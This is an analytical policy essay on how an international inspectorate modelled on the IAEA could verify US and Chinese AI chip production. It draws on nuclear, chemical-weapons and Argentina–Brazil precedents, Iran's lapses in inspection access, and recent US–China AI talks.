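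Baker argues that declarations are useful even when they are false, because a cheating state has to tell more detailed lies, which are easier to disprove. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed the intended use as acid filtration.

Such comparisons work best when the two figures come from different governments. IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* describes a supply chain spread over Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan, the United States and elsewhere. If one of these countries reported a false figure for scanners, that figure would have to be consistent with the figures other countries reported for optics and resist. If China made everything in the table, one government would supply both figures in every comparison.

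Inspectors would then have to visit the toolmakers and count machines on the assembly floor. The Additional Protocol's ban on systematic checks makes sense for hundreds of nuclear workshops, but a chip agreement could drop it for the few companies that assemble complete scanners.

### A visit to an undeclared clean room

A clean room is a factory hall with filtered air, where dust cannot spoil the wafers. Suppose that a state's companies have bought four light sources more than their scanners and spares explain. A trading company with no fab has been buying immersion resist, and satellite images show a new windowless building near its warehouse, with gas tanks and exhaust scrubbers. The state has declared no fab there. An inspectorate with powers like the IAEA's could proceed as follows:

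1. **Question.** It asks the state about the light sources and the building. The state replies that the sources are spares, and that the building makes power chips for electric cars on old equipment. It cannot say where two of the spares are.
2. **Notice.** The inspectorate gives 24 hours' written notice, with its reasons and a list of what inspectors will do. It orders satellite images for the hours in between, to see whether lorries leave.
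3. **Entry.** Inspectors arrive with state escorts. Some stay at the gates, as American and Russian inspectors could under the START I missile treaty, where they were also allowed to inspect departing vehicles.
4. **Inspection.** The others go to the lithography area first, then to the mask store, the resist store and the gas and water plant.
5. **Settlement.** The inspectorate closes the question, adds the building to the list of fabs, or reports that it could not reach a conclusion.

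The state's explanation is plausible because a power-chip factory is a real fab, with a clean room, wafers and lithography tools. To test it, inspectors have to establish what the tools can print, which they can do without learning how the operator uses them.

| Question | What inspectors need to see | What the host may cover |
|---|---|---|
| Can the tool print advanced chips? | Serial plate, wavelength, lens aperture, any immersion equipment | Control screens and process settings |
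| How much has it printed? | Exposure counter, resist records | The order of the steps and the settings for each |
| Is the product likely to be an AI chip? | Outline of one die on a wafer | The circuit pattern |
| How many designs does the fab make? | Number of mask sets, and masks in each | The images on the masks and the customers' names |

If the tools are old models that cannot print fine circuits, the inspectorate can accept the explanation for the building, though it still has to find the two missing light sources. If they are immersion scanners, the inspectorate adds the fab to the list and asks how many chips it has already made. Suppose the counters show 700,000 exposures, which at 70 per wafer is 10,000 wafers. With 60 dies on each wafer and half of them working, the state would have to account for 300,000 AI dies.

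If the operator has wiped the counters, inspectors can estimate output from resist deliveries and electricity bills, and interview the staff. Baker and colleagues consider interviews simple and well precedented, but are unsure how well they work against skilled liars. They also suggest that an agreement could treat a state's complete refusal of entry as a violation in itself, so inspectors would not first have to prove what was in the building.

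Inspectors should be able to make some visits without suspecting a violation, as the IAEA does when it selectively checks declared nuclear sites. An agreement could define a site as all buildings connected by an automated wafer track, such as the two SMIC fabs that SemiAnalysis describes. Inspectors could then follow the track into the unlisted fab without alleging a violation.

### What an operator could remove in 24 hours

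An operator could remove nearly all the evidence of what the fab has been making. Masks fit in small cases and data drives in a bag, and staff can stay at home. A standard carrier holds 25 wafers, so a lorry with 100 carriers could carry 2,500 wafers, or 150,000 dies at 60 per wafer. Finished dies take up even less space.

An operator could not relocate its scanners just before an inspection, because taking one apart, moving it and getting it to print accurately again takes weeks. ASML says that its customers cannot move an EUV tool without its help. The EUV prototype in Shenzhen fills nearly an entire factory floor, according to the Reuters report in OODA Loop's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*. An operator could wreck a scanner or remove its light source and serial plate, but inspectors would still find the heavy base it stood on and the pipes that served it.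 The air-handling system, water plant and gas lines would also remain, because they are part of the building.

A visit at 24 hours' notice is therefore much better for finding a hidden fab than for finding the dies it has made. If 150,000 dies have already left the site, inspectors can prove that the state had an undeclared fab and may be able to estimate how many dies are missing, but they will have to look for them in data centres.

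In practice the operator may have more than a day's warning, because the state learns what the inspectorate suspects from the first question about light sources and could take weeks to answer it. A chip inspectorate would need the IAEA's power to request access without first asking for an explanation, and would have to decide each time whether surprise was worth more than hearing the explanation.

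### Traces of a fab

Uranium particles can reveal a nuclear site even after the equipment has been removed. Chipmaking leaves no comparable evidence, because its residues include silicon, copper, tin and fluorine compounds, all common in other industries. Inspectors could not tell from these residues whether a room had been used to make 7-nanometre AI chips or cheap sensors.

But a working fab is much harder to hide from remote observation. It uses power and water around the clock and needs special gases and a special building, and its operator has to buy machines and hire people who can run them. Koopmanschap and Barten list fabs among the industrial sites with a high, steady electricity load, together with smelters, paper mills and chemical plants. The other entries in the table are inferences from how fabs work.

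| Trace | What a fab shows | What looks similar | Does it separate an advanced fab from an ordinary one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Heavy use day and night | Smelters, paper mills, data centres | Barely; advanced wafers take more power each, but outsiders do not know how many there are |
| Water | A plant for ultrapure water and waste treatment | Display and solar-cell factories | No |
| Gas | Nitrogen plant, toxic-gas stores, scrubbers | Display and solar-cell factories | Partly; EUV tools need a steady supply of hydrogen |
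| Construction | Clean room on a floor that resists vibration | Display factories, some laboratories | Partly; finer patterns tolerate less vibration |
| Purchasing | Immersion or EUV tools, their resist and masks, and unusually many etching and deposition tools | Very little | Yes |
| Staffing | Engineers who have run immersion or EUV tools | Toolmakers, research institutes | Yes, if inspectors can identify them |

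The signs of a fab that are easiest to see from outside reveal the least about how advanced it is. Scher and Thiergart think governments could use satellites to detect fab construction within a year of deciding to, but warn that data centres can be hard to tell from other industrial buildings in such images. Geophysical sensors can reveal underground construction, though not necessarily its purpose. A state could also hide the power supply. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to a few hundred megawatts, so a secret site would not have to use the public grid.

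Spending and personnel changes are more specific signs of a secret project than high electricity use. For example, 200 experienced lithography engineers might leave their jobs and stop publishing. Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments look for large unexplained purchases and confirm that the relevant experts are not working on a secret project. They estimate that hundreds to thousands of people could contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication, and think that a country would struggle to build the most advanced chips without them.

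A state with its own toolmakers can hide its purchases more easily because no foreign company records the sale. It also controls the staffing records. Purchases and staffing, the two best traces, therefore become less useful as China's chip industry becomes self-sufficient, while its power lines and buildings remain as visible and ambiguous as before.

### Krawec's mapping of IAEA tools

Much of this information is public, including building permits, job advertisements, tenders and patents. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) considers how an AI inspectorate might collect it. Krawec looks for equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, both for AI models and for computing hardware, and asks how hard each equivalent would be to build, whether it needs several governments, who would want it, and how soon it could start.

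Krawec discusses three of the tools in detail:

| IAEA tool | Equivalent for AI | Feasibility | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System, a database of published material | A public database of company announcements, research, patents and hardware shipments | High | Researchers could build it without anyone's consent |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme, for information beyond a state's obligations | AI developers publish more about incidents, audits and safety tests | Medium | It depends on companies' goodwill |
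| Physical Inventory Listing, an itemised list of nuclear material | Data centres list their chips, memory and other hardware in confidence | Low | It needs a central body with the power to demand the list |

The IAEA's database gathers new items twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Software ranks the items by likely relevance, and analysts then confirm or discard each one, spending between five minutes and an hour a day on this. A similar database for fabs could track lithography patents or gas-plant permits.

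Krawec rates tools by how easily they could be introduced, not by how many violations they would catch. The database rates high because it needs no cooperation from the suspected state, but for the same reason it contains only information that state has failed to keep secret. The annex for toolmakers and the right to enter an undeclared clean room would probably rate as low as the inventory list, since both need an authority that does not exist. Krawec recommends comparing several independent sources of information, as the IAEA does. The easier tools would then support the harder ones, since the database could reveal an inconsistency that justifies a visit.

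### How much could a state make or hide?

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten expected frontier chip fabs to remain too large and complex to hide in the coming years. Scher and Thiergart similarly write that secretly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult" and that whistleblower programmes might be enough to expose one. Neither pair gives a probability or estimates the smallest fab that a state could hide.

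Koopmanschap and Barten argue that hidden data centres will be a more pressing problem than hidden fabs, even once smaller fabs are sufficient, because a fab would be larger and easier to find than the data centre its chips went into. Even at today's thresholds, they cannot rule out a deliberately concealed data centre with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. Their analysis is purely technical and does not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. They also say it covers active concealment only thinly.

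Their conclusion is convincing for a large new fab on an empty site. It is less convincing for an advanced production line inside an ordinary fab, where the state would have to conceal only a few scanners and the product, not the building, the power supply or the workforce. China has many ordinary fabs, and Chinese engineers already use 28-nanometre-class immersion tools to make 7-nanometre chips. Inspectors would have to enter these fabs to find such a line, because watching for new construction would not reveal it.

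In *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, the AI Futures Project describes the United States and China agreeing in 2029 to develop AI slowly and under mutual inspection, an approach it calls Plan A. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries would trace existing chips through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and would place auditors in chip factories to track new ones. He says the project estimates that they could locate 98.5% of existing chips.

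The supplement on covert projects gives an 80% confidence range of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI computing power that China could hide without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before the deal and did it competently. Alexander reports that a secret project with 1.5% of the world's AI computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

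These figures depend on competent American enforcement and on auditors in every factory that makes AI chips. They also depend partly on judgement. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) states that members of the scenario team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

A hidden fab would undermine the ten-year estimate because it would keep supplying the secret project with chips. A small line that processed 500 wafers a month, with 30 good dies on each, could make about 300,000 chips in 20 months, equal to 1.5% of today's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Chinese dies would probably be weaker than the best foreign ones, though. Larsen's best guess is that a project with a tenth of the computing power progresses one-sixth as fast. If the same relationship holds for smaller changes, a project with twice as many hidden chips from the start would need about six years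 instead of ten.

The two analyses therefore support each other only in part. Plan A's estimate of hidden computing power assumes that nobody has a secret source of new chips, and that assumption is based on the judgement that fabs are too big to hide.

### What inspectors would learn by accident

Inspectors who enter a fab to count scanners will see other things too. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that this exposure is the main reason states fail to agree on arms limits. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the states keep arming, even though an agreement would leave them better off.

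A fab has several kinds of secrets. The process settings that raise yield from 50% to 70% can take years of experiments to find, and a competitor would pay a great deal for them. The equipment list is sensitive because an American inspector at SMIC would learn which imported parts each machine relies on, and Washington could use that information to tighten its export controls and cut off China's supplies.

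The danger is more direct in a military fab, where the number of wafers might reveal how many missiles or radars the state can build, and a detailed plan of the building would help an enemy bomb it. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, a summary of one of Vaynman's seminars, makes the general point that information collected for monitoring can also reveal other capabilities or targets.

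Chips are an especially difficult case for arms control. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) find few barriers to arms control when inspectors can easily distinguish a military technology from civilian ones and civilian industry makes little use of it, as with long-range missiles. Advanced fabs meet neither condition, because they make phone chips and AI chips on the same machines, and much of the civilian economy depends on these fabs.

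### Managed access in a fab

The IAEA handles this conflict through managed access, which lets the host cover what is secret as long as inspectors can still answer their question. This should work well for process settings, because inspectors need to know that a scanner made 700,000 exposures, but not the dose or focus of any of them. The operator could turn off the screens and cover the wafers, and a sealed counter that both sides had examined could provide the number. Inspectors could choose at random which machines to examine, so the host would not have to uncover all of them.

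It would also help at a military fab, but less. The host can hide circuit patterns and the names of weapons programmes, but not the building's location or approximate size. Baker's history of arms control suggests that states can accept this, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But missiles can be moved or replaced, whereas a country may have only one or two fabs that make its military chips.

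Managed access offers the least protection for the equipment list, because inspectors need to check that list. Covering a scanner's serial plate would keep the number secret but would also prevent inspectors from matching the machine to the declaration. The remaining option is to limit who receives the information. Inspectors from third countries could examine the machines and tell member governments only whether the declaration was accurate. China would then have to trust that none of the inspectors worked for American intelligence, and the United States would have to accept their conclusion without seeing the evidence.

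An article in War on the Rocks on AI verification adds that detection must come soon enough to be useful. The more a host is allowed to cover, the longer inspectors need to reach a conclusion by other means. If a fab makes 15,000 AI dies a month, its operator could make another 45,000 during a three-month argument over which screens to uncover.

### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 covers an industry whose ordinary plants can also make weapons, and its members had to protect commercial and military secrets. Its challenge inspections differ from complementary access in who initiates them and in the rules for the hours before inspectors enter.

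| | Additional Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts a visit | The IAEA | Any member state |
| Grounds | Outside declared sites, usually a question or inconsistency | A stated concern that another member is breaking the convention |
| Who can stop it | Nobody, but a state that cannot give access may offer another way to settle the question | Three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council, within 12 hours |
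| Notice | Normally at least 24 hours | At least 12 hours before inspectors reach the country |
| Entry | After the notice period | Up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country |
| Watch on exits | No special provision | Begins within hours of their arrival |

A member under suspicion has no right to refuse a challenge inspection. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and limit inspectors to a sample of rooms of their choosing, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

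A delay of up to 108 hours would matter little for scanners, because the operator could not remove them in that time. The operator could remove wafers and dies, however, so a chip agreement would need inspectors to monitor the exits. The convention's exit monitoring would not be strict enough, because it exempts people and their private cars from inspection as they leave. That gap is tolerable when the suspected item is a chemical reactor, but several thousand AI dies would fit in a suitcase. Inspectors would also need to search bags, or the operator would have to show that the stock of dies matched the production records before anyone left.

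Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have been reluctant to request challenge inspections, and none did so in the first 25 years after the convention took effect in 1997. A request publicly accuses another member, may expose the intelligence behind the accusation, and embarrasses the accuser if inspectors find nothing. Complementary access is politically easier to request, since the IAEA can present a visit as a question about paperwork.

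The IAEA still depends on outside tips to find hidden sites, as Baker's account of Syria, North Korea and Iran confirms. A chip inspectorate could depend less on tips if it visited a random selection of ordinary fabs every year. Those fabs are the easiest places to hide an advanced production line, and their operators would have no reason to see a random visit as an accusation.

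## Why states accepted wider safeguards and whether chip powers would

A state could refuse every inspection described so far, whether of a fab, a toolmaker or an undeclared clean room. Anyone who proposes the IAEA as a model for chips therefore needs a reason to think governments would agree. The usual reason is that they agreed to nuclear inspections, and the argument has four premises:

1. Suppliers had leverage, because they could refuse to sell nuclear fuel and equipment to states that rejected inspections.
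2. States gained more from a general duty, which also bound their neighbours, than they lost by accepting it.
3. The duty applied to the states that the others most wanted to check.
4. Governments had time to build the system before the technology spread too far.

All four premises were at least partly true of nuclear safeguards. The one about who the duty covers is the hardest to apply to chips, because the nuclear duty exempted both the United States and China.

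### The bargain behind the NPT

Many governments disliked safeguards at first. In January 1959 several members of the IAEA's Board opposed the first agreement, which covered one small Japanese reactor. The Soviet Union compared safeguards to a spider's web that would trap developing countries, according to Fischer, who ran the agency's external relations until 1982. India and its supporters accepted inspections only when they saw they could not otherwise get American technology. The Soviet Union began supporting safeguards in 1963, and Fischer thinks its main motive was concern about West Germany's nuclear industry.

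The NPT turned these separate deals into a general bargain. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted comprehensive safeguards. In return, Article IV recognised their right to civilian nuclear energy and promised them the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge, and Article VI committed all members to negotiate towards disarmament.

States also gained assurance about one another. The Soviet Union said the treaty's main purpose was to let other members watch West Germany, which was building plants that could make weapons material. Some East Asian governments saw the treaty the same way with regard to Japan.

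West Germany and Japan were less enthusiastic. Their companies competed with American, British and French companies that the treaty did not require to be inspected. Both countries feared that inspectors would pass on industrial secrets and that inspections would burden only their own companies. To win them over, the drafters of the 1971 system kept human inspections to a minimum and confined routine visits to agreed strategic points in declared plants. Fischer calls these limits on access "crucial", because they made it hard for inspectors to find what Iraq was hiding twenty years later.

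The United States and Britain responded to the complaint about unfair competition by volunteering for inspections. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson said that the IAEA could inspect all American nuclear activities except those with direct national security significance, and Britain made a similar offer two days later. The offers were meant to put American and British companies through the same inconvenience as their competitors, since inspections could not show the absence of weapons programmes that both countries openly had.

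Western Europe also depended on American nuclear fuel. Fischer explains that once the NPT was in force, the United States could not legally keep fuelling Belgian, Italian and West German reactors unless those countries ratified the treaty and accepted comprehensive safeguards. They and Japan ratified it in 1975 and 1976.

### The suppliers' decision of 1992

A state outside the NPT could still buy a reactor by accepting safeguards on that reactor alone. The United States tried to end this with a 1978 law that barred nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states without comprehensive safeguards. But one supplier's condition had little force while others were willing to sell. When the law stopped American fuel shipments to India's Tarapur power station, France supplied the fuel instead.

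In April 1992, a year after inspectors began uncovering Iraq's nuclear programme, the main exporters met in Warsaw as the 27-member Nuclear Suppliers Group. They agreed to sell trigger-list goods to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if it had IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful use. They exempted contracts already signed and exceptional sales needed to keep an existing plant safe.

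The new condition probably had less effect than its place in the history suggests. South Africa, Argentina and Brazil had already signed comprehensive agreements in 1991, and India, Israel and Pakistan still refused to. In 2008 the group exempted India, at American urging, after India agreed to put a list of civilian plants under safeguards. China joined the group in 2004 and kept building reactors in Pakistan, arguing that an earlier deal covered them.

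Supplier pressure therefore worked best on states that needed imports and were willing to go without a bomb. It failed with states that wanted a bomb badly enough, and suppliers gave way when the customer was important enough.

### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar condition for chips. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. The agreement would grow in four phases:

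1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identifier and an entry in a registry.
2. Companies record every change of custody, and auditors check chips at random.
3. Manufacturers add monitoring features to the chips themselves.
4. The agreement supports the agency's wider safeguards on AI.

Chip suppliers could coordinate more easily than suppliers of nuclear goods. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. If those few companies and their governments coordinated, a state with no fabs that wanted a large data centre would have no other supplier.

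The condition would put less pressure on China. Belfield's proposal builds on the existing export controls, which already deny China the best chips and tools, so suppliers have less left to withhold. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times expect that further restrictions would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Suppliers could instead offer to resume sales in return for inspections, which is closer to the NPT bargain than to the current controls.

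Suppliers would keep more leverage by offering China AI chips than by offering it chipmaking tools. Scanners stay useful for much longer than chips, and a buyer that wanted the next generation of chips would have to keep to the agreement. But supplying chips would also strengthen China's AI industry immediately, which the American controls are meant to prevent, and China would have to trust the suppliers not to cut it off again.

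Belfield's scheme would suit countries such as Germany, Brazil or the Gulf states, which would gain access to chips and some assurance about their neighbours. It is less clear why China would accept certification under a system that the United States and its allies had designed. In a related proposal for a US-led project to build frontier AI, Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase.

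### The five states that the general duty exempted

No nuclear-weapon state has accepted comprehensive safeguards. The NPT was meant to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons, so its drafters had little reason to count the plutonium of states that already had them. The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the treaty all eventually made voluntary offers to accept some safeguards, and later signed versions of the Additional Protocol.

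| State | Voluntary offer first in force | Additional Protocol first in force |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1978 | 2004 |
| United States | 1980 | 2009 |
| France | 1981 | 2004 |
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 1985 | 2007 |
| China | 1989 | 2002 |

These agreements are much weaker than other states' agreements. The United States has at times listed more than 200 plants as open to inspection, but the IAEA has inspected only a handful at once because it prefers to spend its budget in countries where a diversion would matter. Even the American protocol, the broadest of the five on paper, lets the government withhold information and refuse access on national security grounds.

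The exemption nearly blocked the Additional Protocol as well. Hirsch (2004) recounts in *The IAEA Additional Protocol* that Belgium, Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain resisted American efforts to strengthen the draft because it would not apply to the United States. President Bill Clinton broke the deadlock by promising to apply the new measures in the United States as fully as its position under the NPT allowed. The American protocol took effect 12 years after the Board approved the model, long after many other states had accepted theirs.

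A chip agreement that copied these exemptions would still cover a lot of production. Most AI chips come from Taiwan and most of their memory from South Korea, and both have been subject to nuclear inspections for decades. But the United States and China, the two countries most worried about each other's AI programmes, could each build unmonitored fabs at home. The nuclear system could exempt the leading powers because its main purpose was to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, but a chip agreement meant to restrain those powers could not work if it exempted them.

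The nuclear-weapon states have accepted intrusive inspections under other treaties. Under the 1987 US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, around the clock until 2001. Soviet and then Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah. Each side let the other in because it got the same right in return. The inspectors' job was simpler than it would be at a fab, because they were looking for missiles several metres long.

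The Chemical Weapons Convention, which includes China, is another counterexample. It gives every member the same duties, and international inspectors visit chemical plants in both China and the United States. But the American law that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. Washington would probably want similar exceptions in a chip agreement, and Beijing would then ask for them too.

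### How Argentina and Brazil came to inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil are the closest nuclear precedent for the United States and China, because they were rivals that had built their own enrichment plants. Both had refused to join the NPT, which they regarded as discriminatory. In November 1983 Argentina announced that it had enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion at a secret plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. In September 1987 Brazil announced that it had also mastered enrichment, using its navy's centrifuges. Each government told the other's president before it told the public.

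Suppliers had no sale to which they could attach inspections of these plants. The two governments opened them to each other step by step.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 1985 | Presidents Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina and José Sarney of Brazil declare their programmes peaceful and set up a joint working group |
| July 1987 | Sarney visits Pilcaniyeu |
| April 1988 | Alfonsín visits the Brazilian navy's enrichment centre at Iperó |
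| November 1990 | Their successors, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, agree on a common system of accounts for all nuclear material |
| July 1991 | A treaty signed at Guadalajara, Mexico, bans nuclear explosives in both countries and creates a joint inspectorate, ABACC |
| December 1991 | The Guadalajara treaty takes effect, and both countries sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with ABACC and the IAEA |
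| March 1994 | The comprehensive agreement takes effect |

ABACC is the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials. Each country reports its nuclear material to the agency, which sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. The IAEA also inspects, and Fischer notes that the two agencies cooperate but can each verify compliance independently. This mutual accounting came into force more than two years before comprehensive IAEA safeguards did. Argentina joined the NPT only in 1995, and Brazil in 1998.

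This arrangement gave each country the same duties and the same rights over the other, which avoided the complaint that had kept both out of the NPT. It also gave each government evidence from its own experts. A US–China agreement could begin the same way, with visits to one fab in each country, then an exchange of tool lists, then regular inspections. Other countries could join later, or an international agency could check the results.

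The political conditions were much easier in South America. Argentina and Brazil had not fought each other since the nineteenth century, and in 1979 they had settled their main dispute, over dams on the Paraná river. Neither had nuclear weapons. Both had recently returned to civilian rule, and the new presidents wanted control over expensive programmes that the armed forces had started or protected.

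Outside pressure also played some part. In 1990, two years before the common condition, West Germany, an important supplier to both countries, announced that it would require comprehensive safeguards for new nuclear exports. This gave both governments a commercial reason to finish what they had begun. The order of events suggests that the pressure helped to complete a rapprochement that was already well advanced, so their agreement does not prove that rivals will inspect each other without pressure from suppliers.

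The United States and China are competing in AI, and both governments see chips as a source of military and economic power. An Argentine inspector at Brazil's enrichment site in Iperó could learn something about centrifuges, but Argentina was not going to take Brazil's customers. A Chinese inspector in an American fab might learn things that would help the Chinese chipmaker SMIC compete.

Brazil has guarded its technology even under this friendly arrangement. In 2004 it hid the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind panels and argued with the IAEA for months over what inspectors could see. They agreed that inspectors could check the pipes and connections while the centrifuges stayed covered.

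Neither country has accepted the Additional Protocol. Both argue that their mutual inspections provide enough assurance, and in 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group accepted their arrangement as an interim substitute for the protocol in sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. The precedent is therefore good evidence that rivals can agree to check each other's declared plants, but much weaker evidence that they would let each other search for undeclared ones.

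### Iran's consent and its withdrawal

Iran has twice accepted and then ended inspectors' searches for undeclared nuclear activities. According to the IAEA, Iran signed the Additional Protocol in December 2003 and applied it voluntarily until February 2006. It applied the protocol again from January 2016, under the nuclear deal agreed the year before, until February 2021, but has never ratified it. Inspectors have therefore had access under the protocol for a little over seven of the past 23 years.

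Both times, Iran ended the access when a wider political bargain broke down. It first did so in 2006, when the IAEA Board reported it to the Security Council. Iran later traded access for sanctions relief under the nuclear deal, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, and Iran then withdrew the access. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, uses the American withdrawal to show that a major power can undermine an agreement by changing its mind.

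In a 2021 letter quoted by the IAEA (2021), Iran gave eight days' notice that it would end special monitoring of the manufacture of centrifuge components, among other measures. That monitoring is the nearest nuclear equivalent to watching the makers of lithography tools. If a chip agreement made monitoring of toolmakers a voluntary addition, a government could end it just as quickly.

Iran was also able to delay inspectors while it was applying the protocol. In January 2020 the agency asked to take samples at two undeclared sites. Iran refused, and let inspectors in only in August and September, after a Board resolution and a visit to Tehran by the agency's head. The inspectors still found uranium particles. A seven-month delay would do far more damage at an undeclared fab, because the operator would have time to remove even the scanners.

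The situation has since become much worse. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks. Later that month Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a new law. By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, according to the agency head's statement to the Board (IAEA, 2025). The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026.

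Inspectors have not entered the bombed sites since June 2025. In the quarter before the Board's November 2026 meeting, they inspected only the Bushehr power plant, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the IAEA does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told it about in June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit that plant on the day the bombing began.

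Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens further attacks, but will resume its obligations when conditions allow. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) replies that no state may suspend a comprehensive safeguards agreement under any circumstances. This legal position is strong, but in a year and a half it has not gained inspectors access to any of the bombed sites.

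On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes Council action as unlikely because both can veto it. A chip inspectorate would face the same obstacle whenever it accused the United States or China, since each could veto any measure against itself.

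Supporters of inspections can fairly point out that governments know about the missing uranium because inspectors had measured it. Losing access is also a warning, as long as other governments can respond to it. But Iran's experience gives states a new reason to refuse inspections. Iran had declared its main enrichment plants, and two of its adversaries bombed them. No published evidence shows that inspectors' data guided the attacks, but a Chinese official could still ask whether declaring China's fabs might one day help an adversary target them.

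### How long the nuclear system took to build

The United States, Britain and Canada first called for safeguards on nuclear energy in November 1945. The IAEA approved its first safeguards agreement, which covered one small reactor, in 1959. It took 17 more years for comprehensive safeguards to cover most of the industrialised world, and another 16 for suppliers to make them a common condition of sale.

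Chip negotiators may not have 17 years. If talks began in 2027 and took that long, the agreement would arrive in 2044. Even under the cautious forecasts described earlier, China would have its own advanced immersion scanners before then, so suppliers would have lost much of their leverage before the general duty replaced it. Belfield also expects the necessary institutions to take years or decades to build, although the first steps could come much sooner.

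The full nuclear timetable may overstate how long chip verification would take, because much of the delay was political. Argentina and Brazil brought the treaty creating their joint inspectorate into force within five months of signing it. The nuclear deal with Iran began to be implemented in January 2016, six months after the governments agreed on it. In both cases, though, inspectors could draw on decades of IAEA methods, while nobody has yet tested a method for counting dies in a working fab with a reluctant operator.

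Governments also saw the nuclear danger more clearly in 1945 than they see the danger from AI now. Wasil points out that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made the nuclear threat obvious, while experts still disagree about whether and when advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Consensus could form quickly after a serious AI incident, as support for stronger safeguards did after the discoveries in Iraq. It would help if inspection methods had been tested before then.

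### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

American and Chinese officials are talking about AI, but their governments have not announced any agreement to inspect chips or fabs. The talks grew out of a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that officials had held a first dialogue by late September, while President Donald Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

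Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Washington that month. Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough. They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

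The leaders agreed on the need for "minimum guardrails" at a third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States tightened its restrictions on AI chip exports to China just before the summit. An incident channel lets one government ask the other what happened, but gives it no way to check the answer.

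Five days after the Shenzhen summit, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve Chinese and Western researchers. They examine how the two countries could turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that each could check. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and recommend that both sides trust the research behind any verification tool. They say the methods differ in maturity and that practical arrangements still need testing and discussion with governments and industry.

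The paper is encouraging mainly because researchers from both countries wrote it together, though it does not commit either government to anything. Its emphasis on jointly trusted research addresses a problem any fab inspection would have, since neither country would accept a sealed counter or a camera that only the other had examined.

Supporters of an agreement think the United States and China have a common interest in slowing AI development. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, argues that researchers working on the control of AI lack time more than anything else, and that the two countries could give them more. An article on the website of Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing, says the heads of AI companies in both countries are coming to agree that safety is important. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that in July 2026 leading figures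 at the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

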